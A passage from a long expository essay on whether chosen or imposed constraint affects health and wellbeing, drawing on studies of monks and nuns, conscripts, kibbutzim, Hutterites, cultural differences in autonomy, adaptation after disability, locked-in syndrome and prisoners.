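| | German population, 1924–26 | Bavarian orders, 1910–40 | German population, 1970–72 | Bavarian orders, 1955–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.7 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Women | 43.9 | 42.1 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

In the earlier period, monks lived about as long as other men. By the later one, they lived 4.5 years longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 5.3). Nuns at first lived shorter lives than other women, probably because many nursed patients with tuberculosis. About 4 per cent of nuns aged 25 died before they were 30, twice the proportion among other women. Once tuberculosis had declined, nuns lived almost exactly as long as other women.

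Luy concluded that biology gives women at most one extra year of life, and that men outside the cloister had fallen behind everyone else in life expectancy. The research now covers about 16,600 members of religious orders in Germany and Austria, and Petrík still estimates in *Why monks outlive other men* that monks live about five years longer than other men.

These figures make it unlikely that decades of obedience take many years off the lives of people who choose it. Obedience could still do some harm, because a monastery also removes dangerous jobs, money worries and some unhealthy habits, and those benefits could outweigh the harm. Such harm is easier to reconcile with the figures for women. Luy (2011), in *Sex differences in health and mortality*, listed the lack of any effect of cloistered life on women as an open question. Perhaps women had less to gain than men because fewer women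 smoked or did dangerous work, but a benefit and a harm of similar size would produce the same result.

Evidence on how monks and nuns feel is thinner. According to CARA, a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University, the epidemiologist David Snowdon followed 678 American nuns and found that they were happier and healthier than laywomen. *Czech and Slovak Members of Religious Institutes* calls the research on members' health sparse and rather ambiguous, though mostly positive. Bowen and Luy (2018), in *Community Social Characteristics and Health at Older Ages*, surveyed 1,041 members aged 50 or over in 156 communities. Members of communities with more conflict rated their health as worse, even after the researchers accounted for each member's own part in the conflict. A monk can't choose his companions or easily get away from them, so a bad community may hurt him more than bad neighbours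 would hurt someone else.

### Whether orders simply admit healthier people

Monks might live longer because of traits they had before they joined. Canon law (IntraText edition) requires superiors to admit only people with suitable health, character and maturity, and to consult experts if necessary. Character may matter as much as health. In 2001 Deborah Danner, Snowdon and Wallace Friesen analysed short autobiographies that 180 nuns had written at an average age of 22. Those who expressed the most positive emotion were far more likely to be alive six decades later, although all had lived under much the same rules. An order that prefers cheerful novices would therefore tend to have longer-lived members, regardless of how life in the order affected them.

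In a review of death rates among clergy reported by The Independent, Benedictine monks had a death rate almost half that of the general population. The rates for Baptist and Lutheran ministers and Episcopal priests were also at least 25 per cent lower than the general population's. These ministers and priests can marry, own houses and change jobs, so part of the monks' advantage probably comes from habits or backgrounds that religious professionals share.

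Selection doesn't fully explain the monks' lower mortality. Orders examined applicants' health before the Second World War too, and their monks had no advantage then. Deaths among 1,523 contemplative monks, who live in silence and strict seclusion, also went from 25 per cent above the expected number before the war to 24 per cent below it afterwards. Screening could account for this only if it had become far more effective. A more likely explanation is that tuberculosis disappeared from monasteries while smoking and heart disease spread among men outside. Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, also report that monks die from accidents, suicide and other external causes about as often as other men, whereas one would expect fewer such deaths if monasteries attracted only cautious men.

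Selection through leaving is harder to deal with. Schmitz and colleagues counted each monk who left only up to the day he went, and excluded anyone who left or died before 30. This is standard practice when researchers cannot trace leavers, but it means that the results describe people who could tolerate monastic life. If the unhappiest novices go home in the first year, the monastery's death rate does not reflect them. This selection is partly inherent in chosen constraint, since being able to leave is one of the things that makes it chosen, but nobody should expect the same results from people who have to stay.

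### Volunteers and conscripts

Armies impose similar rules on volunteers and conscripts. Comparing the two groups directly is misleading because volunteers tend to be keener and often get different jobs and longer contracts. During the Vietnam War, some Americans volunteered only because they expected to be drafted and wanted to choose their branch.

The draft lottery avoids some of these problems. The American government drew birthdays at random, and men whose birthdays came up early could be drafted. If the draft had no effect on survival and half of all birthdays were eligible, about half of the men who later died should have had eligible birthdays. Conley and Heerwig, in *The Long-Term Effects of Military Conscription on Mortality*, made this comparison for men born between 1950 and 1952, using women, who were not drafted, as a check. They found no effect on deaths overall or from any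 particular cause. Hearst and Newman, in *Proving Cause and Effect in Traumatic Stress*, had earlier found more suicides and fatal traffic accidents among draft-eligible men, and the suicide rate stayed higher for at least 13 years. The effect may have faded as the men aged, or it may be too small to detect reliably.

Small effects of service are easy to miss because many eligible men never served and some exempt men did. Suppose eligibility raised the proportion who served from 10 to 30 per cent, and service caused five extra deaths per 1,000 men who served. The eligible group would then have only one more death per 1,000 than the exempt group (0.2 × 5).

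Even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of compulsion, because the men who served also risked going to war. *The long-term effects of war exposure on psychological health* (2024) surveyed 5,024 men and used another lottery, in which the Turkish army assigns conscripts at random to bases, some of them in areas of armed conflict. Every conscript in the comparison had to serve, so the study can estimate the effect of war exposure but not of compulsion.

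Peacetime draft lotteries would be a better test, but researchers have mostly used them to study earnings, crime and political attitudes. In Argentina, Sebastián Galiani and colleagues found in 2011 that conscription made men more likely to get a criminal record later. This harm could come from a late start at work as easily as from resentment. The lotteries therefore give little reason to think that a year or two of compulsory service shortens lives, and almost no evidence on how conscripts feel compared with volunteers under the same orders.

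### Kibbutzim and Hutterite colonies

Members of a traditional kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement, shared their property and income. Committees assigned their work, but each member had a vote in the general assembly and so kept a share in collective control. Hutterites, a Christian group living mostly in western Canada and the northern United States, also own nothing individually. Baptized men elect a colony's managers, and women have no vote.

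In the 1950s Joseph Eaton and Robert Weil tested the Hutterites' reputation for being almost free of mental illness. Among 8,542 people they found 199 who were or had been mentally ill, 53 of them with a psychosis. Severe illness was no rarer than in several other populations, but families usually cared for patients at home. A close community with a settled purpose apparently did not prevent serious illness, though it may have made the illness easier to live with.

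Those who leave are again a selected group. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better educated and more skilled members were more likely to leave their kibbutz, presumably because they could earn more elsewhere, so their departure is weak evidence about whether communal rules made them unhappy. Helen Rose Ebaugh, a sociologist and former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left an important role, including other former nuns, for *Becoming an Ex* (1988). Many described doubts that had grown over years, followed by an anxious period in which they belonged to neither their old life nor a new one. People who leave a marriage or a profession can go through something similar, so difficulty after leaving does not prove that an institution damaged someone.

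### Consent, endorsement, exit, purpose and status

Chosen and imposed constraint differ in several ways at once:

| | Chose to enter | Can leave | Shared purpose | Standing with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk in temporary vows | Yes | When the vows run out | Strong | Often respected |
| Volunteer soldier | Yes | When the contract ends | Usually | Often respected |
| Conscript | No | When the term ends | Varies | Varies |
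| Adult born in a Hutterite colony | Chose baptism, not birth | Yes, but without property | Strong | Mixed |
| Prisoner | No | When the sentence ends | Rare | Stigmatized |

Some monks and nuns never consented to enter. In seventeenth-century Venice, noble families put daughters into convents to avoid paying large dowries. Some families of lower rank did the same, including Arcangela Tarabotti's. She spent her life in a convent and wrote furious attacks on fathers who did this. She lived by the same rule as the willing nuns around her, so for her at least, the lack of consent made an enormous difference. Her case alone cannot show how most such women felt. PsyPost's *Study of Buddhist monks suggests celibacy can have surprising evolutionary advantages* describes Tibetan parents who sent a younger son to a monastery, which reduced competition between brothers. The researchers counted the family's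 children and grandchildren, and the reported results do not cover the monks' contentment.

People can also stop believing in a life they chose. A woman may take her vows gladly at 22 and no longer believe in them at 40, while a reluctant conscript may come to think his service worthwhile. Self-determination theorists call this second process internalization and would expect the conscript to do better afterwards. After the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, Rome released people from their vows more readily, and thousands of priests, monks and nuns left. Their original consent was evidently not enough to keep them content. Consent at entry may matter mostly because people who choose a life are more likely to go on endorsing it.

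The option of leaving could help even those who never use it. Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise and gave some of them a button that would stop it, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Most never did, yet they later persisted much longer with unsolvable puzzles than people who had no button. Being free to leave a monastery may work in the same way, but an experiment with half an hour of noise is weak evidence about a lifetime there. Soldiers who sign up for six years have consented but cannot leave immediately. Comparing them with novices, who can leave, would be informative if the two lives were not so different in other ways.

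Jeremy Kark and colleagues came closest to isolating purpose. In a 1996 study, they compared death rates over 16 years in 11 religious kibbutzim and 11 similar secular ones. Both shared property and made decisions collectively, but the death rate was nearly twice as high in the secular kibbutzim. Purpose may not explain the difference, because religious members might have had healthier habits and secular kibbutzim had their own purpose in socialism and building a country. Still, the result suggests that benefits credited to communal life itself may come from what members believe or do together.

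Status inside the monastery seems to matter little for survival. Schmitz and colleagues compared "padres", who have theology degrees and hold most of the leading positions, with "brothers", who work as cooks, gardeners and gatekeepers. Among 2,421 monks, the two groups' survival did not differ significantly in any of six birth cohorts. In the largest cohort, born between 1900 and 1919, brothers died at an average age of 75.1 and padres at 74.1. In the general population, Austrian men with degrees live about seven years longer than men with only compulsory schooling, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Less educated monks do not die earlier* (2025).

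In many orders before the 1960s, brothers had no vote in the monastery's governing assembly, yet they lived as long as monks who had more say. This fits badly with the idea that low control at work itself makes low-ranking civil servants ill. Equal housing, food and medical care may remove most of the harm of low rank. But brothers were respected members of a respected community, so their survival isn't evidence about the effects of stigma. Survival also doesn't measure how often they wished for a higher position.

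Of these explanations, continuing endorsement and purpose have the most support, though they are very hard to separate. For example, a monk who loses his faith keeps his cell, meals and timetable, but loses both his reason for obeying and his sense of purpose.

### People born into a community

Hutterite children do not choose colony life, but Hutterites baptize only adults, usually in their early twenties, and regard the decision as voluntary. By then a young woman has left school early, has no money of her own, and knows few people outside the colony. If she refuses baptism, she cannot marry in the colony, and if she leaves, she takes almost nothing with her. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld this rule in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), when it refused a share of a Manitoba colony's property to men whom the colony had expelled for joining another church.

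Her baptism is still more than a formality. Young Hutterites, especially men, often go away to work for a while, and many come back after seeing the alternative, which is much better evidence of consent than never having left.

Parents may also choose a constraint that harms their children. Many kibbutzim once had infants sleep in a communal children's house, away from their parents. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared 23 infants who slept there with 25 kibbutz infants who slept at home. In a standard test of how children respond to brief separations, 48 per cent of the infants who slept communally were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those who slept at home. The parents' belief in the arrangement did not protect the babies. Kibbutzim later gave up communal sleeping, partly because parents who had grown up with it did not want it for their own children.

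For people born into a community, consent therefore depends on what happens when they are old enough to refuse. The number who stayed would be much better evidence of consent in a colony that paid a leaver's rent for a year and let her visit her family than in one that sent her away with nothing.

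## Secondary control and cultural differences in the need for autonomy

A monk who hoped to teach but has to work in the kitchen can ask his abbot for another job, or he can learn to value cooking. Asking is an attempt at primary control, or changing the world to fit one's wishes. Learning to value cooking is secondary control, or changing one's wishes, expectations or interpretations to fit the world. If secondary control works well enough, people could lose much of their power over events without becoming unhappy. Some psychologists think that people in East Asia rely on it more than Americans do, and that autonomy matters less to them as a result.

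### Four forms of secondary control

The American psychologists Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder, in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982), drew this distinction because they thought learned helplessness researchers had misread passivity. Someone who stops trying may have given up, but she may also be protecting herself from disappointment or putting her faith in someone more powerful. They described four forms of control, and argued that people can use each one either to change an outcome or to adjust to it. Here is how an imaginary man waiting for a kidney transplant might use them:

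| Form | To change the outcome | To adjust to it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Finds out which hospital has the shortest wait and registers there | Expects a long wait so that he won't be disappointed |
| Illusory | Wears a lucky shirt to appointments, hoping it will bring a kidney sooner | Thinks of himself as a lucky person and trusts his luck |
| Vicarious | Persuades an influential doctor to argue his case | Puts his faith in his surgeon and feels stronger for it |
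| Interpretive | Studies his illness to find ways of slowing it | Decides that the illness has taught him what matters to him |

None of the adjustments makes a kidney more likely to arrive, so they are not control in the contingency sense. Rothbaum and colleagues thought the motive behind them mattered more than whether they were called control. In their view, people who look passive are often trying to fit in with their circumstances.

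Rothbaum and colleagues drew some of their evidence from an experiment that Mettee published in 1971. Participants failed one test, did well on a second, and then had a chance to change their answers on the second. Those who expected a later interview that would very likely confirm their earlier failure were more inclined to reject their success, by changing correct answers, than those who expected no more feedback. When Mettee told people that the interview was certain to confirm their failure, they kept their correct answers, presumably because they no longer had any hopes to protect. Rothbaum and colleagues concluded that people will give up a success to avoid later disappointment. If so, secondary control can do harm, because the participants who changed correct answers spoiled a result they had achieved.

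### Whether adjustment is valuable in itself

Rothbaum and colleagues thought people do best when they combine primary and secondary control. Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz, who had earlier run the experiment with student visitors in a retirement home, gave primary control priority. They argued that evolution favoured animals that tried to affect their surroundings, because such animals were better at finding food, shelter and mates. Their reply to a cross-cultural critique was titled *The primacy of primary control is a human universal* (Heckhausen and Schulz, 1999).

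Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2010), in *A Motivational Theory of Life-Span Development*, cite experiments with babies as part of the evidence. Newborns who had learned to make something happen became upset when it stopped depending on what they did. Four-month-olds who had learned to turn their heads for milk kept doing so when they were full. In another experiment, children and rats both preferred rewards they had produced to the same rewards delivered regardless of what they did.

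On this theory, secondary control is useful because it supports primary control. An injured runner who stops caring about races can put her energy into coaching, and telling herself that the injury was bad luck protects the confidence she will need. Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2019), in *Agency and Motivation in Adulthood and Old Age*, add that whether it is better to persist or let go depends on whether the person can still reach the goal and how much pursuing it would harm her other goals.

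Morling and Evered (2006), in *Secondary Control Reviewed and Defined*, returned to the original idea of secondary control as fitting in with the world. They define it as both accepting a situation and adjusting oneself to it, and it can be worthwhile even if it never leads to influence over events. Parker, in *Perceived control and treatment interventions in competitive achievement settings*, treats students who accept their situation but do not adjust to it as having relinquished control.

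This dispute is partly about what makes a life successful. Heckhausen and colleagues judge a person's development by how much primary control they achieve across their whole life. They reject satisfaction as the standard because people rationalize their failures. By their standard, a contented person with no influence cannot be doing well, so no survey of contented people could refute them. If lives are judged by wellbeing instead, the value of adjustment remains an open question. The experiments with babies don't settle it. They suggest that the wish to affect things appears very early and without being taught, but newborns can't yet adjust in ways such as finding meaning in an illness or taking pride in a surgeon's skill.

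### When acceptance helps

Acceptance seems to help most when people can do little to change their situation. In Wrosch and Heckhausen's (2002) study of life regrets, younger adults felt less intense regret if they thought they could still do something about it, while older adults felt less if they thought they could not. *Primary and Secondary Control Strategies for Managing Health and Financial Stress* (Wrosch, Heckhausen and Lachman, 2000) reports that, among 3,490 adults, seeing the good side of a bad situation was more closely related to wellbeing in older people than in younger ones.

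The benefits of secondary control may depend less on age than on hardship. *Dynamic benefits of finding the silver lining*, a study of people during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that younger adults benefited from secondary control even in ordinary circumstances, while older adults did so mainly when they were short of money. This result comes from a supplementary analysis, so it is tentative.

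Dying people have few opportunities for primary control over their illness. *Integration of Psychosocial Theory into Palliative Care* says acceptance may reduce their distress without changing their circumstances, and counts trust in a doctor as a form of secondary control. Healthy people can also prepare for losses they expect. In *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, a 71-year-old man says he knows his health will not last and has "come to relish every day".

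But sick and frail people benefit from primary control too. Heckhausen and colleagues describe a trial in which Gitlin and colleagues helped older people find ways to manage everyday activities they had difficulty with. Afterwards, the participants had less difficulty, were less afraid of falling, and were less likely to die during the follow-up. The programme included occupational and physical therapy, so better balance and safer homes may have kept people alive, whether or not they felt more in control. Even so, a woman who had simply accepted that she could no longer use her bath would not have had these benefits.

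*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* found that people who let go of goals more readily tended to have less stress (*r* = −0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14), but also made less progress towards their goals (−0.15). The link with distress was weaker (−0.12) in the longitudinal studies and experiments. According to *You have to let go sometimes*, finding new goals is generally more closely related to wellbeing than giving up old ones, and only finding new goals predicts more positive feelings.

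Acceptance is therefore most likely to help someone who has judged correctly that she can't change her situation and who has something else to pursue. An institution that took away people's old aims would do less harm if it left them room for new ones. The institution could also benefit if people accepted things that it could easily change. Their contentment might then reflect an adaptive preference, one they formed because they had nothing better to choose.

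### Japan, America and choices made by mothers

In 1984 Weisz, Rothbaum and Thomas Blackburn argued that Americans put more value on primary control and Japanese people on secondary control. They found this contrast in child-rearing, religion, work and psychotherapy. In Morita therapy, which a Japanese psychiatrist developed, patients learn to accept their anxiety and get on with their lives instead of trying to get rid of it first. The Japanese psychologist Hiroshi Azuma replied that "secondary control" covered too many things, since a person may yield out of politeness, out of affection, or because she expects to get her way later.

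Beth Morling, Shinobu Kitayama and Yuri Miyamoto later asked American and Japanese students to recall times when they had influenced their surroundings and times when they had adjusted to them. The Americans remembered more times when they had influenced their surroundings, and more recent ones, while the Japanese students remembered more times when they had adjusted. This supports the claim that habits differ between the two countries, but it doesn't show that adjusting often makes people happier.

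Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's 1999 experiment is the best-known evidence that choice itself matters less in some cultures. They gave anagrams to 105 children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, about half of them white and half of Chinese or Japanese descent. Some children chose which category of anagram to do. Others did a category that the experimenter had chosen, or one that they thought their mothers had chosen. The white children solved the most anagrams when they chose for themselves, and spent the most time on anagrams in a later free period. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. In a second experiment, which used a computer game, Asian American children did best when they thought their classmates had chosen.

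The first experiment had about 18 children in each of its six groups, and small experiments on choice have often exaggerated the effects of choice, as the research on motor skills showed. The choices were also trivial, and children who are glad to let their mothers pick a word puzzle may feel differently about major decisions, such as whom they marry.

Self-determination theorists object that Iyengar and Lepper varied who made the choice, not whether the children endorsed it. In 2008 Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam found, in three small experiments with Chinese children, that making their own choice mattered less to those who were close to the adult who would otherwise choose for them. In a fourth study, of 99 adolescents, those who felt more autonomous were also more motivated. Culture may therefore affect whose choices children are happy to accept, while acting willingly matters in both cultures.

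### What the meta-analyses found

*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2018) combined 22 samples from the United States and 14 from East Asia, with 12,906 participants in total. People who felt more autonomous tended to be happier and more satisfied with their lives (*r* = 0.46). The correlation was 0.48 in the American samples and 0.43 in the East Asian ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26).

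This is good evidence against a big difference between the two regions, because the East Asian correlation would be near zero if autonomy hardly mattered to people there. But Yu and colleagues calculated that they had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a small difference, such as correlations of 0.48 and 0.40. Most of the East Asian samples came from mainland China and only two from Japan, and many of the participants were students. All of them rated their own autonomy and wellbeing, so the correlation has the same weaknesses as others in self-determination research.

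Research on parenting covers far more countries. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, published online in 2024) pooled 238 studies of 126,423 people. Children whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have higher wellbeing (*r* = 0.30). Children whose parents used guilt, threats or the withdrawal of love tended to be more anxious, depressed or unhappy (*r* = 0.26). Neither link varied reliably with region, national individualism or how much a country's culture emphasizes deference to authority.

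In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support*, Pinquart and Nguyen (2026) reviewed 404 studies from 53 countries and distinguished between parents encouraging volition and encouraging independence. Volition means making choices that reflect the child's own values and interests, with or without a parent's help. Independence means thinking and solving problems without help. Children whose parents encouraged volition had fewer emotional problems such as anxiety and depression (*r* = −0.22), and the link was about as strong in hierarchical countries as in egalitarian ones. The link with encouraging independence was weaker on average (−0.13), and weaker still in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. Pinquart and Nguyen suggest that children there may take encouragement to be independent as a lack of care.

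These results are compatible with those of Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, who looked for studies that used self-determination theory's definition of autonomy, which is close to volition. Countries also differed little overall. In Pinquart and Nguyen's results for emotional problems, only 8 per cent of the variation was between countries, compared with 70 per cent between studies of the same country.

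The evidence for distinguishing volition from independence is weaker than these figures suggest. Parents who encourage one usually encourage the other, and Pinquart and Nguyen could classify only about 60 per cent of the studies. National hierarchy made a reliable difference to emotional problems but not to aggression and delinquency. Pinquart and Nguyen found no effect of individualism, but nearly 85 per cent of the results from the least individualistic countries concerned volition, so they had little chance of detecting an effect on independence there. Correlations with emotional problems were about 0.10 stronger when the same person reported on both the parents and the problems. This difference is more than half the average correlation of 0.18, so children's moods may account for much of that correlation.

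### National comparisons of freedom

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. In 2008 Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported that happiness had risen since 1981 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and tended to rise more where people had come to feel freer. Many of these countries had also become richer, more democratic and more tolerant, so it is hard to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of feeling freer.

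Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer (2011) compared 63 societies and found that a country's individualism predicted its people's wellbeing more consistently than its wealth did. But country averages do not show whether the freer people within a country are happier. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used data on individuals to examine this. According to Yu and colleagues, that study found that people who felt autonomous had higher wellbeing in all the cultures it covered.

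The link between perceived control and wellbeing may depend more on culture. Cecilia Cheng and colleagues (2013) combined studies from 18 cultural regions and found that people who thought outside forces ran their lives tended to be more anxious, but this link was weaker in collectivist societies. Someone who expects her family to look after her may be less frightened by having little control over events.

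### Which claim of universality survives

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "autonomy" for several things. Suppose Mei studies medicine because her parents, whom she trusts, chose it for her, and she lives at home at their expense. She has little independence and did not make the choice herself, but she thinks it was a good one and is glad to be training as a doctor. A researcher who measured independence or individual choice would give her a low score for autonomy, while one who measured endorsement would give her a high score. If Mei is happy, she is a counterexample to the view that everyone needs to choose for themselves, but not to self-determination theory, which defines autonomy as endorsing what one does.

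The questionnaires do not clearly distinguish between endorsing one's life, feeling free to decide how to live, and having control over outcomes. More than half of Yu and colleagues' samples used a scale on which people score higher if they feel free to decide how to live. Mei might say she does not feel free in this way, even though she endorses her life. The World Values Survey question combines choice with control over outcomes, so two people could give the same answer for different reasons. The similar correlations in China and America therefore suggest that feeling free to decide matters to many Chinese people too, which is more than self-determination theorists need to claim.

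The best-supported claim is that people who act willingly tend to be better off than people who feel pressured, in every region that researchers have studied well. The evidence is mostly correlational and allows for modest differences between cultures. There is much weaker support for the stronger claim that people everywhere do best when they are independent and make their own choices. The studies also don't show that people in hierarchical cultures are content to let just anyone decide for them. In Iyengar and Lepper's experiment, the Asian American children did worst when the experimenter, a stranger, chose for them.

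## Adaptation after lost freedom and the problem of adaptive preferences

People who use secondary control to come to terms with a loss of freedom may eventually say they are as content as before. Their wellbeing may have recovered, or they may only be rating it by a lower standard. Even if it has recovered, they may still be worse off, because they may have stopped wanting things that would have made their lives better.

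Hedonic adaptation is people's return towards their earlier level of happiness after a good or bad change. Large household surveys seldom include people in prisons or other institutions, so the best long-term evidence comes from people who become disabled. Disability takes away control over many everyday things but doesn't by itself put anyone else in charge, so this evidence applies only indirectly to lost freedom.

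### Recovery after disability

In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that the groups were tiny and that the disabled people were less satisfied than the comparison group, although many writers have cited the study as evidence that people recover fully from almost anything. Brickman and colleagues also had no ratings from before the accidents.

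In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on 679 people in a German survey and 272 in a British one who had developed a long-term disability. Both surveys followed the same people from year to year. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations after they became disabled and recovered little in the following years.

Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and found more recovery. In the British survey, which rates life satisfaction from 1 to 7, they had five consecutive years of data on 61 people who became disabled. Their average satisfaction was 4.8 in the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. In a larger analysis, severe disability lowered satisfaction by 0.60 points at first, but by 0.41 points, about a third less, among people who had also been disabled for the previous three years. For moderate disability,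 the effect was 0.20 points rather than 0.41, about half as large.

These figures come from a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at other times. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a random-effects model, which also draws on differences between people, the recovery disappeared. Lucas's method was closer to the random-effects model. Fixed effects seem better suited to the question, because people who stay disabled for years may have been less happy all along, which would hide any recovery in a comparison between people. Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain the disagreement, though, and people did not routinely return to where they started in either analysis.

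More recent work also suggests partial recovery. Stöckel, van Exel and Brouwer (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 British adults who developed a long-standing illness or disability, though more than half reported no substantial difficulty in daily life. Their life satisfaction dropped and then partly recovered, while their ratings of their own health recovered less. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development* describes a similar difference. People seem to become more satisfied with their lives while they still think their health is poor.

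Adaptation also varies with the event. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) reports that people on average adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years. Their satisfaction recovers more slowly after a partner's death, and the effects of unemployment and disability last longer still. Part of the recovery may also come from real improvements in people's circumstances. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation depends partly on how people cope and on their surroundings, and is not just a feeling wearing off as a smell does. A man who has lost the use of his legs may become happier because he moves to a flat with a lift. Residents of an institution that never changes its rules get fewer improvements of this kind.

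### Locked-in syndrome

A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone fully conscious but unable to speak or to move anything except their eyes. People with this condition, called locked-in syndrome, communicate by blinking or looking up and down, although some later regain a little speech or movement. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their wellbeing from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 (72 per cent) chose 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 among these 47 and −4 among the other 18.

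The survey shows that some people can be happy after losing nearly all physical independence, but it is much weaker evidence about how many are. Seventy-seven people did not reply, and 26 left out essential answers. If all of these people were unhappy, 28 per cent of the 168 were happy, and if they were all happy, the figure was 89 per cent. The true figure is probably below 72 per cent, because people who skipped the wellbeing questions were in more pain than those who answered. Respondents also needed a carer's help to reply, which could have made it awkward to admit they were unhappy. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome* adds that the survey could not include people who are unable to communicate at all.

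Respondents who had lived with the syndrome for longer were happier. They may have adapted, but Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may also die sooner, leaving the happier ones to answer surveys. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 67 people in 2007 but only 39 in 2013. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that nearly 75 per cent of the 39, or about 29 people, had a stable or better quality of life six years later. They made up about 43 per cent of the original group.

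Only half of the happy respondents in Bruno and colleagues' survey wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. They may have valued their lives less than their ratings suggest, or they may have feared further brain damage. The survey had no comparison group of healthy people of the same age.

Most respondents lived at home, and many probably had a partner who tried to do what they asked. A woman who can blink to have a window opened has more control over it than a healthy prisoner whose window does not open. Respondents who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy, perhaps because they could influence their carers more easily, though they may also have been less severely disabled. These results are not evidence about people whose carers ignore their wishes.

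### Mood during a prison sentence

Studies of prisoners provide more direct evidence about lost freedom. For *Mental disorders and mental health symptoms during imprisonment*, Gabrysch, Fritsch and colleagues (2019) interviewed 73 people in Chile during their first weeks in prison and again three years later. The proportion with major depression fell from 64 to 32 per cent. Those who worked or studied in prison improved more than the others. Gabrysch and colleagues also cite a review of 15 earlier studies, all from rich Western countries, which tentatively suggested that prisoners' symptoms ease with time. *Longitudinal trajectories of mental health problems and their association with reoffending*, a Dutch study, suggests that general distress improves more slowly than depression.

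The Chilean study, like Zamble's study of Canadian prisoners, began when the men and women had just arrived, so it can't show whether they returned to how they had felt before prison. Nearly a third still had major depression after three years. About half had been out of prison at some point in between, and their symptoms improved more than those of people who stayed inside throughout. The study is good evidence that the shock of arrival fades, but not that people recover fully while confined.

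### When people use the scale differently

Someone's rating can also rise because they have changed how they use the scale. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, which hurts far more. Afterwards they rate the same chronic pain at 5. Researchers call this scale recalibration. A prisoner who has spent a month in solitary confinement might give ordinary prison life a higher rating than before, even though it feels no better.

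Recalibration is one kind of response shift, a change in the standards or values by which people judge their lives. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes two others: reprioritization, in which people give different weight to parts of their lives, such as family and work, and reconceptualization, in which they change their idea of what a good life is. Recalibration is a measurement error, but a man who comes to care more about his grandchildren and less about travel may really be happier with a life in which he sees them often and never travels.

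Researchers have several ways to check for recalibration. Bruno and colleagues tied their scale to each person's own memories so that respondents would not just compare themselves with other patients, though paralysed people may remember their past as happier than it was. *Are they really that happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) tested for recalibration in people with lung disease or diabetes and ruled it out. Oswald and Powdthavee also found some recovery on a questionnaire about psychological distress. Recalibration therefore probably does not explain all of the recovery after illness or disability. Nobody seems to have run similar checks on people who have lost their freedom, and they may have more reason to hide their discontent.

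### The fox and the grapes

If a person's mood recovers, it matters why. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants them, so he loses nothing by going without them, according to a theory that counts only satisfied wants. Elster disagreed, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them. He called such a preference adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious process that relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach.

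Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes their own desires. A monk who sets out to enjoy his kitchen work finds more to value in what he has, whereas the fox belittles what he can't have. Elster thought that only the monk's kind of adjustment was compatible with autonomy.

The distinction is about how a preference came about, not whether the resulting life is good. A political prisoner might train himself to stop longing for home and become calmer as a result. This counts as character planning, even though he is still in prison. The distinction is also hard to apply, because people often can't tell whether they chose to stop wanting something or just stopped.

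### Contentment among deprived people

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, argued in the 1980s that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want only what they can get. A government that judged their lives by their satisfaction would underestimate how deprived they were. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. He did not think the widows were healthier. They may have come to expect less, though they may also have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer.

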